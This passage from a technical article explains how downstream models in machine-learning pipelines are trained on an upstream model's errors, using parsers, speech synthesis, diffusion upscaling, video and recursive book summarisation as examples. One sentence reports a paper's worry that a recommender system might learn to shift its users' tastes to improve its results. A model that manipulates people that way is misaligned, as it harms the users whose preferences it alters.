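4. Train the parser on the predicted tags and the gold dependencies.
5. Train a final tagger on the whole treebank, for use with the finished parser.

Each sentence in the parser's training data now has tags from a tagger that was not trained on that sentence. Forward training needs no folds because it trains each new policy on fresh runs.

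### How many folds?

In *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, Agić and Schluter (2017) looked at 70 parsing papers that used jackknifing and found that about 80% used ten folds, with one paper citing only tradition for the choice. The habit seems to come from work on a treebank of *Wall Street Journal* text, where ten folds happen to make the training tags about as accurate as the test tags.

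They tested the choice on treebanks for 26 languages, with 2 to 20 folds and five runs of each setting. The test sentences got their tags from one of two taggers. The first was an ordinary tagger trained on the treebank, which got 94.1% of tags right on average. The second, meant for languages without annotated text, had learned from tags carried over from other languages and got only 71.7% right.

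Folds cannot imitate such a poor tagger. Even with two folds, each tagger trains on half the treebank, and the average accuracy of the training tags stays between about 92% and 95%. Agić and Schluter therefore added a variant in which the taggers train on any chosen share of the treebank, down to 5%, which lowers the accuracy to about 86%. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word:

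| Tags used to train the parser | Tested with the ordinary tagger | Tested with the poor tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Jackknifed, best number of folds | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| Jackknifed, best share of the treebank | 80.8 | 68.6 |
| From the poor tagger itself | 76.2 | 75.4 |

Gold tags were not the best choice in any language. With the ordinary tagger, however, the number of folds hardly mattered. Ten folds scored only 0.2 points below the best setting for each language, which was chosen after seeing the scores. The best number of folds ranged from 2 for German and Italian to 20 for Greek and Polish, but some of that range is probably noise because the score differences were so small.

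With the poor tagger, ten-fold jackknifing scored 4.6 points below the best share, which scored well below training on the poor tagger's own output. For Persian, a parser trained on gold tags got only 25.8% of words right when given the poor tagger's tags, while one trained on that tagger's output got 71.9%. Training on the poor tagger's output required no jackknifing because the tagger had not learned from the treebank and so made its usual errors on it.

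Agić and Schluter's figures also provide the values for the four-way test. Parsers trained and tested on gold tags scored 84.5, so the ordinary tagger's mistakes lowered the score by 4.8 points in total. Jackknifing recovered 1.1 of these points, which is the mismatch error, and the other 3.7 are inherited error. The poor tagger lowered the score by 23.9 points, of which retraining recovered 14.8. Mismatch is therefore a minor part of the loss with a good tagger and most of it with a bad one. Training on predicted tags also slightly reduced accuracy on gold tags, where the best jackknifed parsers scored 0.7 points less than those trained on gold tags.

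Jackknifing works if the parser can learn to use something other than the tags. Agić and Schluter also trained parsers on other languages' treebanks, without showing them any words, and tested them with the poor tagger. Training on predicted tags gave no clear benefit, and it lowered the average score from 49.4 to 48.3 when a parser trained on several languages at once. This is likely partly because a parser that reads only tags has little other information to use when a tag looks doubtful.

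Some newer parsers avoid the problem by dropping the upstream stage. The best parser in *CAIT* (2026), a toolkit for conversations between children and adults, takes no tags as input. Users who want tags can get them from a separate tagger.

### Stacking

The idea behind jackknifing is older than its use in parsing. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed it mainly as a way to combine several models. The method trains every model on all but one example, then uses each to predict the one left out. These predictions become the input of a new training example, with the right answer as its target. Repeating this for every example produces a dataset for a second-level model, which might learn that the answer tends to be 4 when one model predicts 3 and the other 5. The method also works with one model, whose errors the second level learns to predict and correct. Wolpert left examples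 out because a look-up table can answer perfectly for data it has already seen, so only predictions on unseen examples show what errors a model makes.

In *Stacked Sequential Learning*, Cohen and Carvalho (2005) used the same idea to fix a model that takes its own earlier outputs as input. The task was to label each line of an email as part of the closing signature or not. The 617 emails had about 33,000 lines, of which about 10% belonged to signatures. One of their classifiers took as input each line's features and the previous line's label, which was always correct in training. In use, a search procedure looked for the sequence of labels to which this classifier assigned the highest probability.

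| Method | Lines labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| Each line by itself | 3.47% |
| With the previous label, always correct in training | 31.83% |
| The same, with some lines in the training emails swapped at random | 2.18% |
| Stacked, with a predicted label for the previous line | 2.63% |
| Stacked, with predicted labels for 20 lines on either side | 0.71% |
| A conditional random field, which trains on whole sequences | 1.17% |

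The 31.83% error rate is about three times that of a program that never marks a line as a signature. In the training emails, a signature line was always followed by more signature lines, so the classifier gave the previous label too much weight. In many test emails it wrongly marked one line and then marked every line after it. The search didn't prevent this, as in theory it should by weighing the whole sequence, because it relies on the classifier's confidence, which was wrong. The third row supports this explanation, since disturbing the training sequences was enough to remove most of the errors. Bengio and colleagues' random words had a similar but much weaker effect on captions.

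Stacking starts with a classifier that labels each line separately. Cohen and Carvalho split the emails into five folds and predicted the labels in each fold with a classifier trained on the other four. They then trained a second classifier on each line's features plus the predictions for neighbouring lines, given as confidence scores instead of labels.

This replaces the loop with two stages. The first classifier finishes the whole email before the second one starts, so the second classifier's mistakes never become its own inputs. The second classifier can also use predictions for later lines, which a classifier working from top to bottom does not have. The comparison with the 31.83% therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training on predicted labels and how much from removing the loop.

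The same failure also occurred when Cohen and Carvalho marked the answers in lists of frequently asked questions. Using the previous line's label as an input raised the error rate from 8% to 54% on one list and from 7% to 70% on another. The previous label helped on some other tasks. Stacking did better than labelling each line by itself on eight of nine tasks and equally well on the ninth, though each result comes from a single split of the data.

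Stacking with five folds requires training seven classifiers instead of one. When data is plentiful, Cohen and Carvalho suggest training the first stage on one half of it and the second stage on the other.

### Rock types in a borehole

The same problem occurs when the downstream stage is a language-model agent. *GeoMind* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies the type of rock at each depth of a well from instrument readings. A conventional classifier makes a prediction, a search tool finds similar stretches of other wells and their labels, and a language model with 4 billion parameters makes its own assessment. The language model then settles any disagreement. Reinforcement learning trains it to do this by rewarding correct decisions.

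If the classifier and the agent learn from the same wells, the classifier is confident and nearly always right while the agent is training. The agent rarely sees a serious disagreement, so it learns to accept the classifier's answer and not when to overrule it. On a new well, the classifier makes many more errors, and the agent passes them on.

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues split the training wells into folds and give the agent predictions for each well from classifiers trained without that well.

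The folds consist of whole wells. The system reads each well in overlapping windows of 16 measurements. If the folds were made of single windows, a classifier could have trained on most of the measurements in a held-out window.

The other upstream tools also have to exclude the held-out wells. Otherwise the search tool could find the stretch of rock in question, along with its correct label. For every fold, Cheng and colleagues rebuild the search index and the table of which rock types tend to follow each other.

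The complete system did better than the classifier alone on all four of their datasets. On wells from a Kansas gas field, for example, its F1 score was 0.458, against 0.416 for the classifier. But they report no results for a version without the folds, so the size of the problem in this system is unknown. The folds may also overcorrect. One dataset has only three training wells, so each temporary classifier learns from at most two and is probably worse than the final classifier, which learns from all three. An agent trained on the temporary classifiers' predictions might then rely too little on the final one.

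### Reading what a search has found

Many question-answering systems search a collection for relevant passages, then use a language model, called the *reader*, to answer from them. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, examined what happens when the search is better or worse in use than it was in training. Their reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, pairs each passage with the question and processes each pair separately, then draws on all the passages while writing the answer.

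They define *context quality* as the share of passages that support the answer. To control it, they built the inputs themselves, mixing 1 to 3 relevant passages with enough irrelevant ones to make 10, 25 or 60 in total. They used another reader model to label the relevant passages, with a form of two-fold jackknifing so that no model labeled passages for questions it had been trained on.

The table takes two extreme cases from their results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It gives the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

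| | Tested with 3 relevant passages in 10 | Tested with 1 relevant passage in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 in 10 | 93.0 | 10.6 |
| Trained with 1 in 60 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

Training on poor contexts raises the score on them from 10.6 to 55.9, so about 45 of the 82 points lost are mismatch error. The other 37 would count as inherited in the four-way test, but they are not unavoidable, because every context contained a passage with the answer and a better reader might have found it. The table also shows that training on poor inputs hurt performance on good ones much more for the reader than for the parsers. On good contexts, the reader trained on poor contexts scored almost 16 points lower than the one trained on good contexts.

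These two cases differ in both the number and quality of passages, but Akimoto and colleagues found that the number mattered much less. When they held the number at ten, the pattern was the same on a smaller scale. A reader trained with 3 relevant passages scored 53.9 when given only 1 relevant passage, compared with 69.8 for a reader trained with 1.

Part of the cause is how the readers distribute their attention, the weights that determine how much each passage contributes to the answer. With 3 relevant passages among 60, an even distribution would give the relevant ones 5% of the weight. In one later layer, a reader trained on contexts where 3 in 10 passages were relevant gave them 11.3%, and one trained on contexts where 1 in 10 were relevant gave them 21.8%. Readers trained on poor contexts had learned to focus on a few passages, which may make them overlook useful ones when most of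 the passages are good. When Akimoto and colleagues fixed the ratio of attention between relevant and irrelevant passages by hand, the differences between the readers shrank.

This suggested a fix that needs no retraining. A passage that receives total attention a gets a new weight proportional to a^(1/τ), where τ is adjustable. Two passages with 60% and 40% of the attention get 69% and 31% at τ = 0.5, and 55% and 45% at τ = 2. A reader needs a small τ when it moves to poorer contexts and a large τ when it moves to better ones. The adjustment improved readers on contexts unlike their training contexts, but choosing τ requires some questions with known answers from the new setting.

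Mixing qualities in training is another option. Akimoto and colleagues emphasise that even a mixture fits best when the mixture in use is the same. Yet their figures make it look like a good compromise. A reader trained on equal parts of 1, 2 and 3 relevant passages in 10 came within 2.3 points of the best reader at every level:

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 in 10 | Tested with 2 in 10 | Tested with 3 in 10 |
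|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| Equal parts of all three | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 |

These experiments cover one reader design of one size, on questions whose answers appear word for word in the passages. Larger language models may be less sensitive. The experiments also set passage quality by hand, whereas a developer would run the search system over the training questions. If that system had learned from those questions, it would presumably find unusually good passages for them, just as a tagger does unusually well on the treebank it was trained on. Splitting the questions into folds would therefore be useful here too.

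### Upgrades that make the system worse

A downstream model that has adapted to its upstream model's errors may do worse when those errors disappear. When Agić and Schluter's parsers trained on the poor tagger's output are given tags from the ordinary tagger, which is right far more often, their average score rises by less than a point, and in 9 of the 26 languages it falls. Dutch drops from 72.6 to 67.6 and Persian from 71.9 to 66.3. These drops are ordinary mismatch error, and retraining on jackknifed tags more than reverses them, bringing Dutch to 73.8 and Persian to 83.1.

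Wu and colleagues study upgrades that do harm even *after* the downstream model has been retrained, which they call self-defeating improvements. In symbols, their split of the downstream model's excess error is:

ℓ(w) − ℓ(w\*) = [ℓ(w†) − ℓ(w\*)] + [ℓ(w_H) − ℓ(w†)] + [ℓ(w) − ℓ(w_H)]

Here ℓ is the error rate or another measure of loss, and w is the downstream model that training produced. w\* is the best model of any kind, w† is the best model limited to the upstream model's outputs, and w_H is the best of those limited models within the trainable class. The first bracket is the inherited error. The second grows if the new outputs require a more complex downstream model than the class contains, and the third grows if learning from them takes more data. An upgrade is self-defeating when the sum of the three brackets increases.

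Wu and colleagues found examples in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. An upstream model estimates each point's *disparity*, or how far it shifts between the two images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so nearby points have large disparities. With a constant of 100, misjudging a disparity of 10 as 9 changes the estimated depth from 10 to about 11 metres, but misjudging 2 as 1 changes it from 50 to 100 metres.

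The old upstream model had trained to minimise errors in depth, which made it concentrate on distant points. The new one trained to minimise errors in disparity and was better on that measure, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. It was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors for each version. The scores below are the average precision of one of the two detector designs, where higher is better:

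| | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Pedestrians, detector trained at all distances | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, detector trained only within 20 metres | 30.5 | 34.2 |

The small drop for cars probably comes from inherited error. Most cars are far away, where the new model is less accurate, so its test score rewarded the wrong thing.

That cannot explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model is better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had more trouble learning what a pedestrian looks like because its training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they removed the distant pedestrians from training, the upgrade helped, as the last row shows, but this detector's best pedestrian score in the table still comes from using the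 old upstream model. The second design did benefit, reaching 46.1 with the new model and nearby pedestrians only, compared with 43.0 for the original set-up.

Upstream errors can also carry useful information that a downstream model cannot recover by retraining once they are corrected. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two upstream models that make mistakes on different inputs. The downstream model can identify each point's class exactly from the combination of their outputs. Correcting all of one model's mistakes makes some of these combinations identical, and the downstream model can no longer tell the classes apart. The example is artificial, but they argue that related models, such as one that predicts clicks on an advertisement and one that predicts purchases, could depend on each other in a similar way. An upstream model's own test score does not measure this effect, so the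 safe way to judge an upgrade is to retrain the later stages and test the whole system.

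## Speech and image generators built in stages

A parser's correct answer stays the same when a tag is wrong, so its developers can train it on whatever the tagger produces. Speech and image generators are harder to train this way because there are many good ways to say a sentence or draw a dog. If the first stage generates a new dog, no photograph of that dog exists for the second stage to learn from. One solution is to guide the first stage so that its predictions stay close to a real recording or picture. Another is to train the second stage without the first, using deliberately corrupted gold inputs.

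### Tacotron 2

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser built from two separately trained networks. The first reads text and predicts a *spectrogram*, a chart of how much energy the voice has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column, or frame, every 12.5 milliseconds. The second, a *vocoder*, is a version of WaveNet that turns the spectrogram into a sound wave one sample at a time, at 24,000 samples per second. Both networks learned from 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker.

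The vocoder's gold input is a spectrogram computed from a real recording. Shen and colleagues trained one vocoder on gold spectrograms and another on predicted ones, then tested each on both kinds. At least eight listeners rated each of 100 test sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Tested on gold spectrograms | Tested on predicted spectrograms |
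|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold spectrograms | 4.522 ± 0.055 | 4.362 ± 0.066 |
| Trained on predicted spectrograms | 4.449 ± 0.060 | 4.526 ± 0.066 |

The real recordings scored 4.582.

The vocoder trained on gold spectrograms scores 0.160 points lower on predicted spectrograms than on gold ones. Training on predicted spectrograms instead recovers 0.164 points, so the whole loss appears to be mismatch error. If the ratings are independent, the confidence intervals imply a mismatch error between about 0.07 and 0.26 points and an inherited error of no more than about 0.08. On gold spectrograms, the vocoder trained on predictions scored 0.073 points lower than the one trained on gold spectrograms, a difference within the margin of error.

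The inherited error was low partly because listeners judged the speech without comparing it with the original recording, so a vocoder could replace lost detail with any other detail that sounded natural. In a direct comparison, listeners slightly preferred the recordings, mainly because Tacotron 2 occasionally mispronounced a word. In a separate set of 100 sentences, Shen and colleagues found mispronunciations in 6 and unnatural rhythm, pitch or emphasis in 23. Most of these errors were probably already in the spectrogram, and a vocoder can do little to correct them.

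### Blurred spectrograms

Shen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to *over-smoothing*. Predicted spectrograms have less detail than real ones because the first network trains to minimise squared error, which favours averages. Suppose the energy in one band is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Predicting 4, a value the voice never produces, gives an expected squared error of 4, compared with 8 for predicting either 2 or 6.

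A vocoder trained on real spectrograms has not learned to turn such blurred ones into good speech, while one trained on predicted spectrograms can learn to supply the missing detail. This might also explain why unexpectedly blurred inputs seem to do more harm (a score of 4.362) than unexpectedly sharp ones (4.449), although that difference is about as large as its margin of error.

### Keeping predictions aligned with the recording

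To train a vocoder on predicted spectrograms, Shen and colleagues needed each frame to line up in time with the recording. If the first network predicted each frame from its own earlier predictions, it might pause longer after a comma than the speaker did. Every later frame would then be paired with the wrong audio, and the vocoder would have invalid targets like those in scheduled sampling.

They therefore ran the trained first network with teacher forcing. It predicted each frame from the text and the recording's previous frame, so its timing could not drift. Each frame was still a prediction, with the usual smoothing, but the recording remained a valid target.

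These predictions are probably slightly more accurate than those the first network makes in use, when it continues from its own frames and may make errors that teacher forcing prevents. The network had also learned from the same recordings, and Shen and colleagues mention no folds like those used for parsers. Still, the vocoder trained on these predictions did as well on freely generated spectrograms as the vocoder trained on gold spectrograms did on gold ones, so any remaining mismatch was small. Unlike a tagger's errors, over-smoothing probably affects training sentences and new sentences alike.

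Teacher forcing doesn't solve the alignment problem in voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. If a system converts Ann's speech into Ben's voice, the result keeps Ann's timing, so it doesn't line up with a recording of Ben reading the same sentence. *Refined WaveNet Vocoder for Variational Autoencoder Based Voice Conversion* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem for a system with an encoder that extracts the content of speech and a decoder that adds a chosen speaker's voice. The researchers fed the system Ben's recordings and set the decoder to produce Ben's voice. The output had Ben's timing and much the same smoothing as converted speech.

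These reconstructions were closer to converted speech than natural recordings were, on a standard measure of spectral distance. Ten listeners found the converted speech more natural when the vocoder's final training used reconstructions instead of natural recordings. The output still varied less than real speech, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on distorted inputs may itself reduce quality somewhat.

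### A vocoder that did not need predictions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *WaveGrad*, trained a vocoder on gold spectrograms and then used it with spectrograms predicted by a Tacotron 2 model. They report that this did no worse than training on predicted spectrograms in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. The set-up differed from the original Tacotron 2 in several ways:

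| | Tacotron 2 | WaveGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | Generates one sample after another | Refines a whole clip repeatedly, starting from noise |
| Training speech | 24.6 hours, one speaker | 385 hours, 84 speakers |
| Spectrogram | 80 bands, up to 7.6 kHz | 128 bands, up to 12 kHz |

Any of these differences could matter. WaveNet generates each sample from its own earlier ones, so errors can affect the sound that follows. WaveGrad has no such loop over time and needs as few as six rounds of refinement. It also trained on about 16 times as much speech from many more voices, so its gold spectrograms were more varied and the predicted ones may have differed less from its training data. The effect of the mismatch might also have been too small for a preliminary test to detect. In Tacotron 2, it was 0.16 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 in each average. Training WaveGrad on the smaller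 dataset, or WaveNet on the larger one, would help separate these explanations.

Training a vocoder on gold spectrograms is also practical, because it can use any large collection of good recordings and doesn't require a finished first stage. Chen and colleagues still tested their vocoder on predicted spectrograms. They note that a similar vocoder developed at the same time was evaluated on gold ones, which is a less realistic test of speech synthesis.

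### Adding noise between two image generators

A *diffusion model* generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of T steps. It learns to do this from real pictures with noise added. At noise level s, a picture z becomes

z_s = √ᾱ_s · z + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_s falls from 1 at s = 0 to almost 0 at s = T. The last level is therefore nearly pure noise.

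Generating large pictures with a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (Ho, Saharia and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into stages. One diffusion model generates a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a second enlarges it to 64 by 64, and a third enlarges that to 256 by 256. Each enlarging model receives the smaller picture as input.

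Shrinking photographs is an easy way to make training pairs for a model that enlarges pictures. In use, however, the model's input is a generated picture, which has errors that shrunken photographs don't have. Ho and colleagues address this with *conditioning augmentation*, which corrupts the small picture during training. When the corruption is noise, training works as follows:

1. Take a photograph x and a shrunken copy z.
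2. Choose a noise level s at random and add that much noise to z.
3. Add a separately chosen amount of noise to x.
4. Train the enlarging model to identify the noise in x, given the noisy z and the value of s.

Training the second stage doesn't require the first, so both models can train at the same time. The photograph also remains a valid target, because the small picture is still a copy of it.

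When the system generates a picture, its small picture must have a matching amount of noise. There are two ways to arrange this:

- **Truncated augmentation** stops the first model at level s, before it has removed all the noise, and passes on the unfinished picture.
- **Non-truncated augmentation** lets the first model finish, then adds fresh noise up to level s before passing the picture on.

If the first model is good, both methods produce similar inputs, and Ho and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well. They recommend the non-truncated version because a developer can store one finished picture and try many noise levels on it.

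### Why noise can help

Suppose one pixel in a generated picture differs by 0.1 from its value in a real one. If both versions receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, their distributions overlap by about 92%, so the enlarging model can hardly distinguish them. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the overlap is only about 32%. Moderate noise hides fine errors but leaves large shapes visible, because the shapes extend over many pixels.

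The noise removes correct fine detail too, so it reduces mismatch error but increases inherited error. This is worthwhile if the enlarging model can generate new detail as good as what was lost. Learned simulators are also trained on noisy inputs to make them more robust to their own errors.

Ho and colleagues first tested the method by enlarging generated pictures from 16 to 64 pixels. Their main measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The table compares the two-stage system with a single model that generated 64-pixel pictures directly:

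| System | FID against training pictures | FID against held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 2.35 | 2.91 |
| Two stages, no noise | 6.02 | 5.84 |
| Two stages, s = 101 | 3.41 | 3.67 |
| Two stages, s = 1001 | 2.13 | 2.79 |

Dividing the work into stages made the pictures much worse without noise, but with enough noise the two-stage system did slightly better than the single model. The highest of the three noise levels gave the best result, so these tests cannot show whether even more noise would be harmful.

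### Generated inputs and gold inputs

A larger experiment, enlarging pictures from 32 to 64 pixels, tested more noise levels. Here s ranges up to 4,000, and one enlarging model handled all the levels because it received s as an input. Ho and colleagues also ran this model on shrunken photographs. The table gives FID against the training pictures:

| Noise level s | Generated input, truncated | Generated input, non-truncated | Gold input |
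|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| 251 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 501 | 1.48 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| 751 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 1001 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| 1251 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| 1501 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Adding moderate noise to generated inputs improves the pictures, but adding more eventually makes them slightly worse. Ho and colleagues explain that an enlarging model with a very noisy input behaves as if it had no input, so it gains nothing from the first stage. Every increase in noise on gold inputs makes the pictures worse. The same happened with photographs outside the training set.

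Noise at s = 751 improved FID by 0.23 on generated inputs but worsened it by 0.19 on gold inputs. If noise had merely reduced overfitting or made the enlarging model better in general, it should have helped on gold inputs too, so the benefit must come from something that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones. Without noise, the enlarging model builds on the first stage's false details as if they were real, and adding noise makes it replace them. This damage is mismatch error rather than inherited error, because a change in the second stage's training and inputs can avoid it.

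The evidence that too much noise does harm is weaker. Even at s = 1501, the results were much better than with no noise and only 0.02 to 0.06 worse than at the best level. The decline was clearer when Ho and colleagues enlarged generated pictures of bedrooms from 64 to 128 pixels. FID improved from 2.30 without noise to 2.06 at s = 251, then worsened to 2.28 at s = 1501. For churches, FID improved from 3.29 to 2.83 at s = 1251 and barely changed at the highest level tested, so the best amount of noise appears to depend on the pictures.

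The best type of corruption varies too. Early attempts to use noise when enlarging to 128 or 256 pixels failed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. Ho and colleagues instead blurred the small pictures in half of the training examples, and applied no blur when using the trained model. The best range of blur improved FID at 256 pixels from 7.26 to 6.18. Noise had worked for bedrooms and churches at 128 pixels, so resolution alone cannot explain why it failed on ImageNet.

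### Telling the model how much noise there is

Imagen, Google's 2022 text-to-image system, uses noise at higher resolutions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that generates 64-pixel pictures and two that enlarge them, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels. Both enlarging models receive a noisy version of the smaller picture and a number from 0 to 1 that specifies how much noise it contains. Ho and colleagues had also used this technique, called *noise-level conditioning*, in their larger experiment.

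Knowing the noise level lets the enlarging model adjust how far it relies on the smaller picture. With little noise, it can preserve fine detail, and with a lot it should keep only the general layout and generate the rest. Without the noise level, it would have to estimate from the picture itself which irregularities are noise and which are texture. Because the level varies at random during training, developers can try different levels afterwards without retraining and keep the one that gives the best pictures.

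Saharia and colleagues call noise augmentation critical for Imagen. It improved both FID and how well the images matched the text. Adding noise during generation also helped the super-resolution models remove artefacts from the smaller images.

Imagen also had a mismatch within each diffusion model, which repeatedly processes its own output. A setting called guidance strengthens the influence of the text prompt, but high values push the predicted pixels outside the training pictures' range of −1 to 1. Over many steps this produces unnatural colours, and sometimes the process breaks down. Saharia and colleagues bring the pixels back into range at every step. They choose a limit based on the predicted picture, clip any values beyond it, and divide all the values by it. With a limit of 2, a pixel of 1.6 becomes 0.8 and one of 3 becomes 1. This corrects the inputs during image generation, without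 changing the training.

### Noise in a newer system

Developers still use noise augmentation. In *Self-Cascaded Diffusion Models for Arbitrary-Scale Image Super-Resolution*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2025) enlarge a picture by running one model in a loop, so each enlargement after the first takes the model's own output as input. To make a picture ten times as wide, the model doubles the width three times and then enlarges the result by another 25%.

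They add noise to the small pictures during training, citing the mismatch that Ho and colleagues had described. In a test on 10,000 faces enlarged eightfold, FID was 22.27 with this noise and 32.29 without it. The comparison doesn't include gold inputs at the later enlargements, so it shows less clearly than the earlier experiment how much of the difference comes from the noise's effect on mismatch and how much from its other effects.

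The system also adjusts each enlargement so that it would match the previous picture if shrunk. This makes the different sizes more consistent, but it also ties each enlargement more closely to the previous picture and any mistakes in it. Noise loosens that connection.

### Aligned predictions for video

Two-stage video generators have begun to combine noise with training on predictions. In *SimpleGVR*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model that enlarges generated videos, and compared three ranges of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. With noise below 0.3, the model left many of the first stage's errors uncorrected. Above 0.6, it strayed from the content of the original video. They judged the range from 0.3 to 0.6 to be the best compromise, although they did so by looking at the videos and not by a numerical comparison.

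A video generator's errors don't look much like noise. *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) lists flicker, jittery motion and shifting colours as typical faults, which develop over several frames. Conventional training methods for video enlargement instead add blur, noise and compression to each frame independently. *UniMMVSR* (2025) points out that artificially damaged frames also keep exactly the same local structure as the originals, while a generator can get that structure wrong.

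Xie and colleagues therefore also create training inputs with the first stage's own errors:

1. Shrink a real video.
2. Mix it with noise, which makes up 30 to 40% of the mixture.
3. Let the first-stage model remove the noise.
4. Train the enlarging model to recover the original video from the result.

The noise erases some of the real detail, and the first-stage model replaces it with generated detail that includes the model's typical faults. Enough of the original layout and movement remains for the real video to still be a valid target. More noise would make the input more like a fully generated video but less like the target. Preserving the layout and movement serves the same purpose as teacher forcing in Tacotron 2, where the previous frame of the recording keeps the prediction aligned with it.

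*SwiftI2V* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same procedure in a system that turns a still picture into a high-resolution video. When the second stage was not trained on inputs with the first stage's errors, artefacts from the first stage remained visible in the finished video, and the system's total score on a standard set of video tests fell from 6.424 to 6.398. That drop is sizeable relative to the range across all the systems compared, which scored between 6.36 and 6.43. Enlarging the first stage's video without a second model scored 6.417, so by this measure the second stage helped only when it had been trained on inputs with those errors.

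### What the two remedies cost

Training on aligned predictions requires a finished first stage and enough computing time to run it on the training data. Video takes a lot of computing, and Xie and colleagues used such data only after 20,000 rounds of training on more simply corrupted videos. Developers may also need to replace the predictions whenever the first stage changes. Corrupting gold inputs avoids this work, but developers have to find a suitable type and amount of corruption and test it on the complete system.

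Aligned predictions also tend to be better than those the first stage produces in use, because every method of alignment gives it part of the answer. Tacotron 2's network receives the recording's previous frame, the voice converter starts from the target speaker's own speech, and the video generators start from a partly visible real video. The training data will therefore lack errors that appear only when the first stage runs without this help. In video generation, such errors could include an object that changes shape or a movement that makes no sense.

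Corruption works best where many details would be acceptable. If noise hides the fur of a generated dog, the enlarging model can invent other fur that looks just as good. But inventing plausible digits for a real car's number plate produces a sharp picture of the wrong plate. The same problem limits the use of random corruption in a voice-command system, where replacing "heat" with another plausible word could switch on the wrong device.

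## Summarising books from summaries of their parts

Losing information matters more when a model summarises text that another model has already summarised than when a model generates an image, because a model can invent a dog's fur but shouldn't invent a missing plot point. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built such a summarising system from GPT-3 at OpenAI and described it in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, a small fraction of a novel, so they divided each book into parts.

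### A tree of summaries

The system summarises short passages of the book, joins the summaries into groups, summarises each group, and continues until one summary is left. These tasks form a tree. The *leaves* are the tasks that read the book itself, while *composition tasks* read only summaries. A task's *height* is the number of steps down to the furthest leaf below it. A typical book has a tree like this:

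| Height | Input | Tasks per book | Longest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

A fact from the book reaches the final summary only if four successive model calls keep it. Errors can also spread between summaries at the same level, because each call receives earlier ones as background. One model does all the tasks, so its input regularly includes its own output.

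### People label the outputs, models write the inputs

A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The team therefore collected labels for single tasks:

1. Run the best available model on the lower part of the tree to write the summaries that the chosen task needs as input.
2. Ask a person to summarise this input, or to choose the better of two summaries by the model in training.
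3. Train on the human summaries by behaviour cloning. Use the choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people prefer, and then train the summariser by reinforcement learning to score well with it.
4. Repeat with newer models, keeping the earlier data.

The method resembles DAgger in that people supply the right response to inputs that models produced, but those inputs came from a different model than the trained one. Training changes the summariser, so its summaries differ from the ones it was trained to summarise. Running the whole tree again therefore always produces unfamiliar inputs above the leaves.

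In DAgger, the inputs gradually stabilize because every new policy runs through the whole task. For much of its project, the OpenAI team took data from only the early parts of the tree, and it changed the training method and the mix of tasks along the way, so its inputs were less likely to stabilize.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues call the problem *auto-induced distributional shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), where it comes from, for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example is a recommender system that changes its users' tastes, and they worry that a system might learn to do this to improve its results. In the book summariser, the shift is only a side effect of training.

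The OpenAI team found that more training on leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, so the benefit of better inputs apparently outweighed the harm from their unfamiliarity. The team did not systematically measure that harm.

### From the first leaves to the full tree

Because the shift is worst late in the book and high in the tree, the team trained on the lower tasks first:

- **First leaves:** the 10 to 13 leaves at the start of a book.
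- **First subtree:** those leaves and the height-1 task that combines them.
- **Full tree:** tasks from every part of the tree.

This order also saved labellers from judging summaries of nonsense. The team moved on whenever the model seemed good enough at the earlier tasks.

Training on composition tasks also changed how the model summarised leaves, so the early stages did not stay fixed the way they do in forward training. The team had first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better.

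### Forty new books

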